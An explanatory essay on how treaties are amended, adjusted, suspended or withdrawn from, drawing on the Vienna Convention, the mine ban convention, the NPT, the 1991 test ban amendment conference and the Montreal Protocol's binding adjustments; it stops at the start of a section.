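# Adjustment and amendment procedures as alternatives to withdrawal from treaties

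## How treaties bind states, change and end

Amendment and adjustment procedures let states change the terms of a treaty while keeping it in force. States turn to them when conditions have changed since they signed, because a rival has grown stronger, a new technology has made an old limit pointless, or compliance has become more expensive. A state can also withdraw, which ends its obligations under the treaty. States have taken one course or the other under treaties on arms control, fisheries, trade and protection of the ozone layer. A treaty that limited which decisions governments may hand to artificial intelligence (AI) would raise the same choice, probably sooner, because the technology changes quickly.

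A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Most of the rules on making, changing and ending treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, which came into force on 27 January 1980. It has 119 parties, according to the United Nations. Many of its rules are defaults that negotiators can replace with their own.

### One treaty from signature to exit

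Suppose ten coastal states share a herring stock and negotiate a treaty under which each may catch at most 50,000 tonnes a year. They begin by adopting the text, which means settling its wording. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that drafted the text or, at an international conference, of two thirds of the states present and voting. Adoption does not bind any state to the treaty. Signature can if the parties want it to, but the herring states, like the parties to many large treaties, leave that to ratification, which is a state's formal consent to be bound, often given after a vote in its legislature. Article 18 still forbids a state that has signed but not yet ratified to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, so it may not fish out the stock while its parliament deliberates.

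The treaty enters into force on the terms it sets, perhaps at the seventh ratification. If it sets none, Article 24 requires the consent of all the negotiating states, so one slow legislature could delay the treaty for the other nine. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith (Article 26, the principle lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda*) and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. An eleventh coastal state that stayed outside has no obligations under the treaty, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent.

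Five years later the stock is shrinking, and one party proposes a limit of 30,000 tonnes. Article 39 allows the parties to amend the treaty by agreement, through much the same steps they used to make it. Under Article 40 every contracting state must receive notice of the proposal and may take part in the negotiation, but no party has to accept the result. If seven states ratify the new limit and three do not, the new limit applies among the seven, while the old limit of 50,000 tonnes still governs relations between any of the seven and any of the three. A state that joins later becomes a party to the new version, unless it declares otherwise, and to the old version in its dealings with the three. Article 41 also lets a few parties modify the treaty among themselves, provided that the treaty does not prohibit this, the others keep all their rights, and the change does not undermine the treaty's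 purpose.

The default therefore favours states that do nothing. The three reluctant states keep their 50,000 tonnes, and the seven may see little point in catching less so that the three can catch as before. But Article 40 applies only "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and negotiators have used this exception to create several types of amendment procedure, some of which bind even states that voted against the change.

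Leaving is simpler if the treaty has an exit clause. Article 54 permits withdrawal on the treaty's own terms, or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Exit clauses usually require six or twelve months' notice but no reasons. Without an exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a departing state normally has to leave the whole treaty, and it remains responsible for violations it committed before it left.

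In *Terminating Treaties* (2012), the law professor Laurence Helfer traces the vagueness of Article 56 to a disagreement inside the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the draft. Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting in 1957, presumed that a treaty without an exit clause lasts indefinitely, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock, in 1963, preferred to sort treaties by type, so that states could leave a trade or technical cooperation agreement but not a boundary settlement, a peace treaty or a disarmament treaty. The compromise contains neither list, so states still argue over what a treaty's "nature" implies. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee replied that it could not, because the rights in the covenant belong to the people living in a country, whatever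 their government does. The UN Secretary-General held that North Korea could not leave without the consent of every other party.

### The plea of changed circumstances

Article 62 is the Vienna Convention rule that deals most directly with changed circumstances. Lawyers call the underlying idea *rebus sic stantibus*, roughly "so long as conditions remain the same". A state that relies on the rule must show a fundamental change, which the parties did not foresee, in the circumstances that existed when they concluded the treaty. Those circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot invoke the rule if the treaty fixes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change.

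Ordinary grievances rarely meet the conditions of Article 62. A change in the cost of fishing, for example, does not obviously transform an obligation to keep the herring catch within 50,000 tonnes, because the limit stays the same. A government that negotiated a limit because it expected a technology to spread will also struggle to argue that the spread was unforeseen. A state invoking Article 62 must then follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties and give its reasons, wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency, and seek a peaceful settlement if any party objects. If its claim succeeds, it may terminate, withdraw from or suspend the treaty, but Article 62 does not entitle it to a better limit.

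Hungary pleaded a fundamental change of circumstances before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, in a case decided in 1997. It had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a joint system of locks and dams on the Danube, later abandoned its share of the works, and gave notice of termination in May 1992. The changes it cited included the disappearance of "socialist integration", which the project had served, the arrival of market economies in both countries, and the environmental damage it now expected. Slovakia answered that none of this altered the nature of the obligations. Both states had joined the Vienna Convention only after concluding the 1977 treaty, so the Court could apply only those Convention rules that restate customary law, which grows out of states' general practice. The Court found that Articles 60 to 62 do so in many respects.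 It rejected Hungary's plea, and the treaty stayed in force even though the political and economic order around the project had disappeared, which suggests that even change on that scale may not satisfy Article 62.

Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force. He attributes this to the doctrine's strict conditions. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) gives a different reason, that few states need such a contested argument because most treaties let them leave without justifying themselves.

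Events in 2025 support both explanations. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, withdrew from the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines (the Ottawa Convention). They used its exit clause, which requires six months' notice, so they did not need Article 62. On 29 June Ukraine's president signed a decree to withdraw as well. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), the ministry argued that Russia, which never joined the convention, had gained an "asymmetric advantage" by using mines on a massive scale, and that nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine ratified. But under Article 20 of the convention, the withdrawal of a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. So in July Ukraine notified the UN that it had suspended the convention. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine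 remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* records that Ukraine cited Article 62 as its justification.

The online magazine Responsible Statecraft lists Austria, France, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the states that objected to the suspension or otherwise signalled opposition, and argues that under Article 65 their notices should have stopped it from taking effect. In December 2025 the parties met in Geneva and concluded that the convention does not permit suspension, which Norwegian People's Aid welcomed in *States Parties Affirm*.

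It is less clear whether Ukraine's legal argument was hopeless. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) maintains that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict. The mine convention supports this better than Article 62 does. Its parties promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", whereas Article 62 expressly excludes only boundary treaties and changes that result from the claimant's own breach. Kolb points out that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have, and that Ukraine may have consented on the implied condition that it would not face a mine-using non-party at such a disadvantage. On the other hand, states have war in mind when they ban the use of a weapon. Kolb leaves the point open, but holds that no state can suspend a treaty immediately by its own declaration.

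### Six ways out of an old obligation

States and commentators often use "changing" or "leaving" a treaty loosely to refer to six different acts, each of which the law treats differently.

| Act | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The parties change the text, and the change normally binds only states that ratify it | Seven herring states ratify a limit of 30,000 tonnes |
| Adjustment | The parties vote to change an existing limit, and the result binds all of them without new ratification | The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, vote to bring forward a phase-out date |
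| Reinterpretation | The text stays the same, and the parties settle on a new reading of it | The herring states agree that "catch" includes fish that crews throw back dead |
| Suspension | An obligation stops operating for a time, while the treaty still exists | A country uses a trade treaty's emergency clause to raise tariffs for a limited period |
| Withdrawal | One state lawfully ends its own obligations | Finland leaves the mine ban convention |
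| Breach | A state remains a party and breaks the rules | Czechoslovakia diverts the Danube in October 1992 without Hungary's consent |

Reinterpretation relies on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account the parties' later agreements about its meaning, and later practice that shows such agreement. Reinterpretation is quick because it needs no ratification. But a court or committee can also change a treaty's meaning more than some parties will accept. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean states denounced human rights treaties after international bodies interpreted them in ways that in effect abolished the death penalty in those countries.

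Helfer distinguishes withdrawal from breach by their consequences, although the two can look alike because in both a state stops doing what it promised. Withdrawal is public and lawful, so the remaining parties have no right to respond with violations of their own, but they may be able to exclude the departing state from the treaty's benefits. A breach is often secret, and a serious one lets other parties respond under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. The other parties may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty towards the violator, and any party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position. These remedies don't apply against a state that never joined the treaty, so Russia's use of mines gave Ukraine no claim of breach under the Ottawa Convention.

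Withdrawal and amendment sometimes overlap. In the International Labour Organization and the International Maritime Organization, a state that ratifies certain revised conventions automatically denounces the older ones, so what is formally an exit is in substance an update. In the best-known figures on the subject, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals and denunciations between 1945 and 2004 from a pool of 5,416 multilateral treaties. Only 191 of the treaties, about 3.5 percent, had lost any party through withdrawal or denunciation. Some of those exits moved states to a newer treaty and left their overall commitment as strong as before.

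### When the balance behind a treaty changes

The balance of gains and losses behind a treaty limit can shift after the limit is agreed, even if the limit stays the same. Suppose one of the herring states could profitably have caught 60,000 tonnes a year without the treaty. Under the limit it gives up 10,000 tonnes a year, and in return the stock does not collapse. If larger trawlers then allow its fleet to catch 120,000 tonnes, it gives up 70,000 tonnes for the same stock. The value of leaving (what a state expects to get if it withdraws, compared with what it gets by staying) has risen sharply, although nobody has broken the treaty. A fall in fuel prices or a rise in the price of fish would have the same effect. So would the eleventh state, which never joined, if it built up a fleet and caught the herring that the others had left in the sea. A state that gains by staying outside in this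 way is a holdout, and its gains also lower the value of staying for everyone inside.

Relative power has a similar effect in arms control. By 2025, the five states that left the mine ban convention had changed their estimate of the danger from a large neighbour outside it, although the convention's text was the same as when they joined.

Treaty terms that look even-handed can also favour states with more wealth and better technology. Senegal denounced two conventions on the law of the sea in 1971, and its president complained that they had profited "the wealthier, the better equipped", while poorer states could only watch others overfish the waters next to theirs. Britain replied that no state could denounce the conventions unilaterally, which did not address Senegal's complaint about who benefited from them.

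Helfer adds some less dramatic causes of strain, such as shifts in what domestic interest groups want and the growth of an international organisation's functions beyond what its members first accepted. He also notes that groups of states have together left old treaties on road signals and ship measurement, and suggests that some of these exits reflect technical improvements that benefited them all.

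Revision is easy in a case like that, but hard when the change benefits some parties at the expense of others. The shift in circumstances that leads one state to ask for new terms gives another a reason to keep the old ones. Under the default rule of Article 40, the second state can keep them by declining to ratify the amendment.

### Flexibility as insurance

Negotiators know that conditions will change, but not how, so they write clauses that let states adapt. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares these clauses to insurance policies. A state that fears a bad outcome will hesitate to join, or will hold out for a weak treaty. If it can revise, readjust or renounce its commitments when the expected benefits do not arrive, it may accept obligations that it would otherwise refuse. But generous clauses can also encourage states to revise or abandon their commitments,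 so drafters have to weigh flexibility against commitment.

He divides the devices into formal ones, written into the treaty, and informal ones, which develop in practice. The formal devices include reservations (statements that exempt a joining state from particular provisions), escape clauses that permit a temporary suspension, amendment and revision procedures, and withdrawal clauses. The informal devices include unwritten side agreements, self-serving interpretations of ambiguous terms, skipping meetings, withholding money and letting a treaty fall into disuse. Some scholars even include noncompliance, as a sort of safety valve.

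The same typology also separates steps a state can take alone, such as withdrawal, from those the parties must take together, such as amendment and revision. Helfer observes that a unilateral device usually reduces uncertainty only for the state that invokes it, whereas a collective one does so for all the parties. But a state that seeks relief through a collective device must first persuade the others.

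States also substitute one device for another. The International Labour Organization allows no reservations to its conventions, but some conventions let a state ratify in parts or exclude particular industries, which has much the same effect. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty from 1947 to 1994, a country could temporarily raise barriers if unforeseen developments led to imports that seriously injured its producers, and its trading partners could retaliate if it did not compensate them. Governments invoked the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they often found it more convenient to press an exporting country into restraining its sales "voluntarily". Helfer reports that such arrangements were in many cases more widespread than use of the clause.

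## Amendments that need ratification, and who can block them

A treaty's amendment clause determines how many governments a state must persuade to get new terms. A full clause has three parts. The adoption rule sets how many parties must agree to the new wording. The entry-into-force rule sets how many must then ratify it, or at least not object, before it binds anyone. The coverage rule sets which parties it binds from that date.

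Which parties an amendment binds can matter more than the vote needed to pass it. Suppose the herring treaty lets seven of its ten parties adopt and ratify the lower catch limit. If the amendment clause binds only the states that ratify, the other three keep their old limit, as they would under the Vienna Convention's default rule. If it binds every party, those three must cut their catch or leave the treaty.

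Drafters can require unanimity or a majority to adopt an amendment, and can count all the parties or only those present and voting. For entry into force, they can require ratification by all parties, by two thirds or by three quarters, or merely the absence of objections before a deadline. Where a clause leaves a gap, the defaults of the Vienna Convention apply, and these usually require unanimous consent. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) identifies 124 possible combinations of these options and finds 52 of them in real treaties.

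### A survey of 691 environmental treaties

Louis Bélanger and Jean-Frédéric Morin, political scientists at Laval University, studied 691 environmental treaties that three or more states signed between 1857 and 2015. Most came from a database that Ronald Mitchell directs. Bélanger and Morin looked in each treaty for rules on changing its main text or its annexes, which often list the species, substances and limits that determine what states must do. They found such rules in 335 treaties, or 48.5 percent. Some treaties have separate procedures for their articles and annexes, so the 335 treaties contained 491 procedures.

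The practice is fairly recent. The only example they found from before 1945 was the North Pacific fur seal convention of 1911, but by the early 2000s almost 70 percent of new environmental treaties had a procedure. Two other scholars, Malgosia Fitzmaurice and Panos Merkouris, had made a similar count and found nearly the same number of treaties with amendment provisions, so the tally looks sound.

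It is less clear how far the results apply to other fields. The collection includes a few treaties on nuclear testing and nuclear-weapon-free zones, but it excludes most arms control and trade treaties and all bilateral treaties. Bélanger and Morin also coded what the clauses permit, which can differ from what the parties do. Governments often seek consensus instead of holding a formal vote, although they can usually guess how a vote would go.

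### Four families of procedure

Bélanger and Morin reduced the 52 combinations to four families, according to what a single unwilling state can do.

Under a hard veto, one state can block an amendment for everyone. For example, the parties to the Arctic states' agreement on oil spills can amend it only if they all agree in writing, and the amendment takes effect 120 days after the last government reports that it has completed its domestic procedures.

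Under a soft veto, one state can prevent an amendment's adoption, but after adoption it can only decline to be bound itself. Amendments to the international treaty on plant genetic resources require consensus among the parties present and then ratification by two thirds of the members, and they bind only the members that ratify. A government can therefore join the consensus to escape pressure from the others but never ratify, which Bélanger and Morin describe as making "empty promises".

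Under a soft majority procedure, no single state can veto the adoption of an amendment, but each state can refuse to be bound by it. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, the parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, three quarters of those voting can adopt an amendment, which enters into force only for the parties that accept it, once three quarters of all parties have done so. Under a hard majority procedure, a majority decides both adoption and entry into force, and no state can remain in the treaty on the old terms.

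| Family | What one unwilling state can do | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Stop the amendment for everyone | 33.8% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Stop adoption, or later keep itself out | 20.4% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | Keep itself out | 39.3% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | Accept the change or leave | 6.1% | 1.40 | 30 |
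| No procedure | Rely on the Vienna Convention's defaults | n/a | 0.10 | 6 |

The shares add up to slightly less than 100 percent because Bélanger and Morin left out two procedures whose adoption rules were too unclear to classify. More than half of all procedures give every party a veto over adoption, entry into force or both. Most of these procedures belong to small treaties, though, so a state that belongs to many large ones will meet majority rules more often than the shares suggest. Bélanger and Morin expected newer treaties to be easier to change but found no such trend. The median year of signature is 1993 or 1994 for each of the four families.

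### Why the averages are only correlations

States have amended treaties with a soft majority procedure 2.75 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for treaties with no procedure. The procedure probably explains some of that gap, because the parties don't have to argue about who may propose a change and how many votes it needs. But states that expect to revise a treaty are also more likely to write a procedure into it, and they then revise it as they had planned.

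The hard veto average is a good reason for caution. States have amended treaties with a hard veto almost nine times as often as treaties with no procedure, and easier voting cannot explain the difference, because a hard veto requires at least as much consent as the Vienna defaults. Soft veto procedures are easier to use on paper than hard veto ones, yet the treaties that contain them have the fewest amendments of the four families.

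The families also differ in subject matter. About 45 percent of soft majority procedures apply only to annexes, compared with 25 percent of the rest. Parties to a treaty on endangered species will want to add an animal to the list every few years whatever the voting rule, so part of the high average reflects how often lists need updating. Trade measures may also matter. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, an analysis of 647 environmental treaties, associates provisions that restrict economic activity with more amendments.

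The averages also count every amendment equally, whether it corrects a list or halves a quota. They do not show how many parties accepted each amendment, and under a soft majority rule, parties that do not accept an amendment keep their old obligations. Bélanger and Morin also did not measure withdrawals, so their figures cannot show whether amendments kept any state in a treaty.

### Powerful states and vetoes

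To measure how unequal a treaty's members are, Bélanger and Morin take the richest party's share of the members' combined GDP and subtract the share it would have if all were equally rich. If the richest of the ten herring states had 40 percent of their combined GDP, the score would be 0.40 minus 0.10, or 0.30. The median score is 0.30 for treaties with no amendment procedure and 0.23 for treaties with one. The most unequal memberships are concentrated in the hard veto family, where a quarter of the scores are above 0.51. In each of the other families, the top quarter of scores starts at 0.30 or lower.

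Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely to have hard vetoes and less likely to have hard majorities. China's treaties tend to have soft majorities, perhaps because China has signed only 90 of the treaties in the collection, compared with an average of 174 for the countries studied, and has mostly chosen large ones. As a hypothesis for later research, Bélanger and Morin suggest that a dominant state does best in open bargaining and does not want to give up that advantage for one vote among many.

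Treaty size complicates the finding. Unanimity is much easier to reach among eight states than among eighty, so small groups would tend to choose vetoes even if their members were equals. Small groups can also be more unequal on this measure. No country produces half the world's output, so a treaty with nearly universal membership cannot score 0.5, while a treaty between one rich country and three poor ones easily can. Powerful states' apparent preference for vetoes may therefore partly reflect a preference for small treaties.

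Still, whatever the reason for a veto, it usually outlasts the balance of power in which the parties agreed to it. The herring state with the largest fleet might insist on a hard veto when it signs. Thirty years later, its fleet has shrunk and a neighbour's has grown. The neighbour wants a larger quota, but the old power still has its veto and can refuse indefinitely. If the neighbour cannot persuade or pay the veto holder, its remaining lawful course is to leave. A veto holder whose fleet has grown is in a stronger position, because it can refuse every cut in its quota while staying in the treaty and hint that it may leave if the others press too hard.

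### Article VIII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has one of the most demanding amendment clauses in force. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and its other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VIII (reproduced in full by the disarmament campaign Proposition One) lets any party propose an amendment. The depositary governments, which keep the official text, must circulate the proposal, and must convene a conference if at least a third of the parties ask for one.

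An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs approval from a majority of all the parties, not just those present. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state and every party with a seat on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Any of these states can also block the amendment at ratification, because it enters into force only when a majority of the parties, again including all of these states, have ratified it. It then binds only the parties that have ratified it.

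The IAEA Board of Governors has 35 members. They normally include the five nuclear-weapon states and a few states, such as India, that are not parties to the NPT, so more than thirty states can each block a proposal, first in the vote and again at ratification. Seats on the Board rotate, but Article VIII counts the members on the day the depositaries circulate the proposal. A state that joins the Board later does not gain a veto, and one whose term ends keeps its veto until ratification is complete, which could take decades.

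In Bélanger and Morin's terms, these thirty-odd states hold a hard veto, while the remaining 160 or so parties are subject to something close to a soft majority. The arrangement protects both sides of the NPT's bargain. The states without nuclear weapons cannot outvote the five nuclear-weapon states to add a disarmament deadline, and the five cannot impose stricter inspections without the consent of the Board members that would have to admit the inspectors. The parties have never amended the treaty.

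### The 1991 attempt to ban all nuclear tests

In the late 1980s a group of states tried to use the amendment clause of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty against two governments that held a veto. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. Its three Original Parties were the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Article II requires a majority of all the parties, including all three Original Parties, to approve an amendment and then ratify it (Centre for International Law, *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1963). The amendment then binds every party, even one that voted against it.

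Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, drafted an amendment that would have added "underground" to the places where the Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests. By August 1988 the group had persuaded Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia to propose the amendment formally, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban negotiations from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The treaty's three depositaries had to call a conference if a third of the parties asked for one. Peace Magazine reported that Tanzania and Papua New Guinea brought the number of requests to 40 in March 1989, which was enough.

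The depositaries, two of which opposed the amendment, still decided when the conference would meet. A British minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 04 December 1989 vol 163 cc27-8W* (1989) shows that they waited until 2 November to announce it and set it for January 1991. It met in New York from 7 to 18 January, according to the catalogue entry for its report, the UN's *Amendment Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon* (1991), though UNIDIR gives 4 January as the opening date. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Annual Report 1991* puts attendance at one hundred states.

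Britain and the United States had made clear that they would block any ban on underground tests, so supporters settled for a decision that allowed the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, to keep pursuing the issue and perhaps reconvene the meeting later. It passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, mainly from NATO members. Britain and the United States voted against the decision but could not veto it because it was procedural. According to Hansard's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, when a member of parliament asked why Britain had opposed even further consultations, the minister answered that the Conference on Disarmament was the best place to discuss testing. In December the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the amendment by 110 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions, according to the voting record in its *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*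 (1991).

Large majorities voted for the effort twice, and 29 months passed between the proposal and the conference, but the 1963 treaty text did not change. UNIDIR nevertheless considers the conference useful, because Alatas and his allies could threaten to recall it over the next few years. That is plausible but hard to measure. The conference received little press coverage, since the Gulf War was about to begin, and UNIDIR itself explains the end of testing largely by domestic politics. A popular movement in Kazakhstan turned against the main Soviet test site, the French Greens did well in the regional elections of March 1992, and Congress forced a moratorium on President George H. W. Bush by attaching it to a spending bill. Governments then negotiated a separate treaty, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, in the Conference on Disarmament, the forum that Britain had preferred.

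The list of veto holders was also out of date. Bélanger and Morin cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a case in which an amendment can bind an unwilling state only if that state has no real stake, because only the Original Parties can carry out the tests that the treaty forbids. That was a fair description in 1963, but India, a party without a veto, exploded a nuclear device underground in 1974. If the two governments had given way in 1991, a majority could have imposed a complete test ban on India without its consent, and India would have had to withdraw to escape it. France and China, which also tested nuclear weapons, had never joined the treaty, so the amendment would not have bound them.

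### When ratification is the obstacle

Domestic law can create a veto that is not in the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* reported that in 1999 the United States Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed, by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed 67. This was a new treaty, but an amendment to the 1963 test ban treaty would have needed the same Senate approval, because Article II of that treaty required American ratification. With all 100 senators voting, 34 could have blocked the amendment for every party.

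Slow ratification does similar damage even when no state votes against an amendment. States in the Antarctic Treaty system adopted an amendment on the protection of Antarctic animals and plants in April 2009. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendment of Annex II to the Protocol on Environmental Protection* (2022), it entered into force for Canada on 23 February 2022, almost thirteen years later. An annex on liability for environmental emergencies, which the same states adopted in 2005, needs the approval of every state that could vote at that year's meeting. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* still lists it as not in force. Few governments can have felt strongly about the rules on animals and plants, so the Canadian delay suggests that a shortage of parliamentary time and the need to draft domestic legislation can hold up a change that hardly anyone opposes.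 More contentious revisions can fail altogether at this stage, as the revised treaty on conventional forces in Europe did when too few of its parties ratified it.

### Clauses that link amendment to exit

Some treaties have an accept-or-withdraw rule, under which a state that does not accept an amendment automatically ceases to be a party. Fourteen of the thirty hard majority procedures in Bélanger and Morin's survey contain one. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 has an elaborate version. Its members are either producers or consumers of timber, and each group holds 1,000 votes, distributed partly by market share. To approve an amendment, the council needs two thirds of the votes cast by producers and 60 percent of those cast by consumers, with at least half the members of each group in favor. Two thirds of the members in each group, holding 75 percent of the group's votes,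 must then accept the amendment. The remaining members then have 90 days to accept it, and those that do not cease to be parties.

The expulsion rule keeps all the remaining parties under the same obligations, which a soft majority procedure cannot do. But expulsion deters a state only when membership gives it something it would miss, such as access to a market. If the herring treaty had such a rule and the three reluctant states refused the limit of 30,000 tonnes, they would be out of the treaty and have no limit. The other seven might do better to keep them in the treaty at 50,000 tonnes.

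Hard majority procedures also constrain powerful states less. Bélanger and Morin were puzzled that some treaties with very unequal members use these procedures, since a dominant state gives up its veto and gets no right to opt out in return. They tentatively suggest that when members can't opt out, every contested amendment raises the question of who will leave the treaty, and a large state's departure hurts the others more. The majority then has to consider whether the amendment is worth losing that state.

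The other sixteen hard majority procedures have no automatic exit. An amendment binds dissenters unless they choose to withdraw, much like the binding adjustments of the Montreal Protocol. States seem to accept this mainly where little is at stake. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, for example, such amendments cannot create new obligations. A few treaties do allow majorities to impose serious changes, including the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty and the Abidjan Convention on the marine environment of West and Central Africa, but Bélanger and Morin found no amendments to any of them.

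The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty lets states withdraw if they have won a change but cannot get it ratified. The protocol prohibits mining in Antarctica. *Introducing the Protocol*, by ASOC, a coalition of Antarctic conservation groups, explains that the ban has no expiry date, although press reports sometimes give one of 2048. In 2048 it becomes possible to request a conference to review the protocol. A majority of the parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in the Antarctic Treaty system in 1991, could adopt a change there. All 26 would then have to ratify it before it took effect.

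Any one of them could therefore stall a change that nearly everyone else had approved. Under Article 25(5) of the protocol, which the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces, a proposal to relax the mining ban must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. If a stalled change has not entered into force within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice of withdrawal from the protocol, which takes effect two years later. For a change adopted in 2048, the earliest exit would be in 2053.

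A state that blocks ratification therefore risks letting the states that wanted to mine leave the protocol. A single government can't create this right to withdraw on its own, since the amendment must first win the majorities needed for adoption. But if the amendment stalls, Article 25 lets any party, including one that voted against it, leave the protocol and its mining ban by giving two years' notice at any time after the three years.

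## Binding adjustments by vote: the Montreal Protocol

The Antarctic protocol lets states withdraw when others stall a change. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a decision at a meeting of the parties can change an existing limit for all of them, so no party can stall the change by failing to ratify it. The treaty restricts the production and use of chemicals that destroy the upper atmosphere's ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the usual coolants in refrigerators.

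Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol under the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (not the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). The 1985 convention called for joint research but required no cuts in ozone-depleting substances. The protocol came into force in January 1989 and has 198 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The UN Environment Programme's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* states that on 16 September 2009 the two ozone treaties became the first in the UN system to achieve universal participation.

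### The steps in Article 2(9)

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. Under the adjustment procedure in Article 2(9), they may use these assessments to change the amount and timing of cuts in any chemical the treaty already controls. They may also correct a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a number that compares the damage it does with the damage from the same weight of a common CFC. In 1995, for example, they lowered the figure for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6.

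The treaty's Secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus, meaning that no party formally objects. They may vote only as a last resort, and the proposal then needs the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority in each of two groups of countries.

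After the parties adopt an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notifies all of them. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an entry in a University of Oregon treaty database, quotes the rule that an adjustment binds every party and takes effect six months after this notice, unless the decision sets a different date. No parliament has to approve it, and no party can opt out by objecting. A government that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty, which takes one year's notice.

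The parties first used this power in London in June 1990. The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption from its 1986 level, and this cut would apply by default unless a two-thirds majority decided otherwise. The London decision, reprinted in the US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required developed countries to reduce consumption to 50 percent of the 1986 level by 1995, 15 percent by 1997 and zero by 2000. It also replaced a freeze on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, with a phase-out by 2000, except for essential uses without adequate alternatives. The parties agreed to review the CFC schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up, and they tightened it that year.

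### Who can block an adjustment

The 1987 voting rule required two thirds of the parties present and voting, who together had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test. Under the new rule, set out in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), the two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for later deadlines under Article 5 and a majority of all the other parties, again counting only those present and voting.

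Suppose three of the ten states in the herring treaty land 60 percent of the catch. Under a 1987-style rule, those three could block a lower limit, because the other seven have enough votes but land only 40 percent of the fish. Now suppose four of the ten states are rich and six are poor. Under a London-style rule, lowering the limit would still take seven votes, including at least three from rich states and four from poor ones. Two rich states or three poor ones could block the change, however little they fish.

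The 1987 rule therefore protected the largest users of the chemicals, which were industrialised economies. Under the London rule, developing countries cannot use their numbers to impose a faster schedule on developed countries, and developed countries cannot impose one on them. But no single country, however large, has a veto.

The consumption test would also have shifted voting weight over time from countries that stopped using CFCs to countries that kept using them. Since developing countries could comply ten years later than the rest, they would have accounted for nearly all the remaining consumption by about 2000. The test was designed to protect the big industrial users, but it would then have given a veto to the countries furthest from completing their cuts.

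The parties needed an amendment to change the voting rule, because Article 2(9) does not allow adjustments to the treaty's procedures. The amendment had not come into force when they adopted the London adjustments, so the old rule still applied.

### How long an adjustment takes

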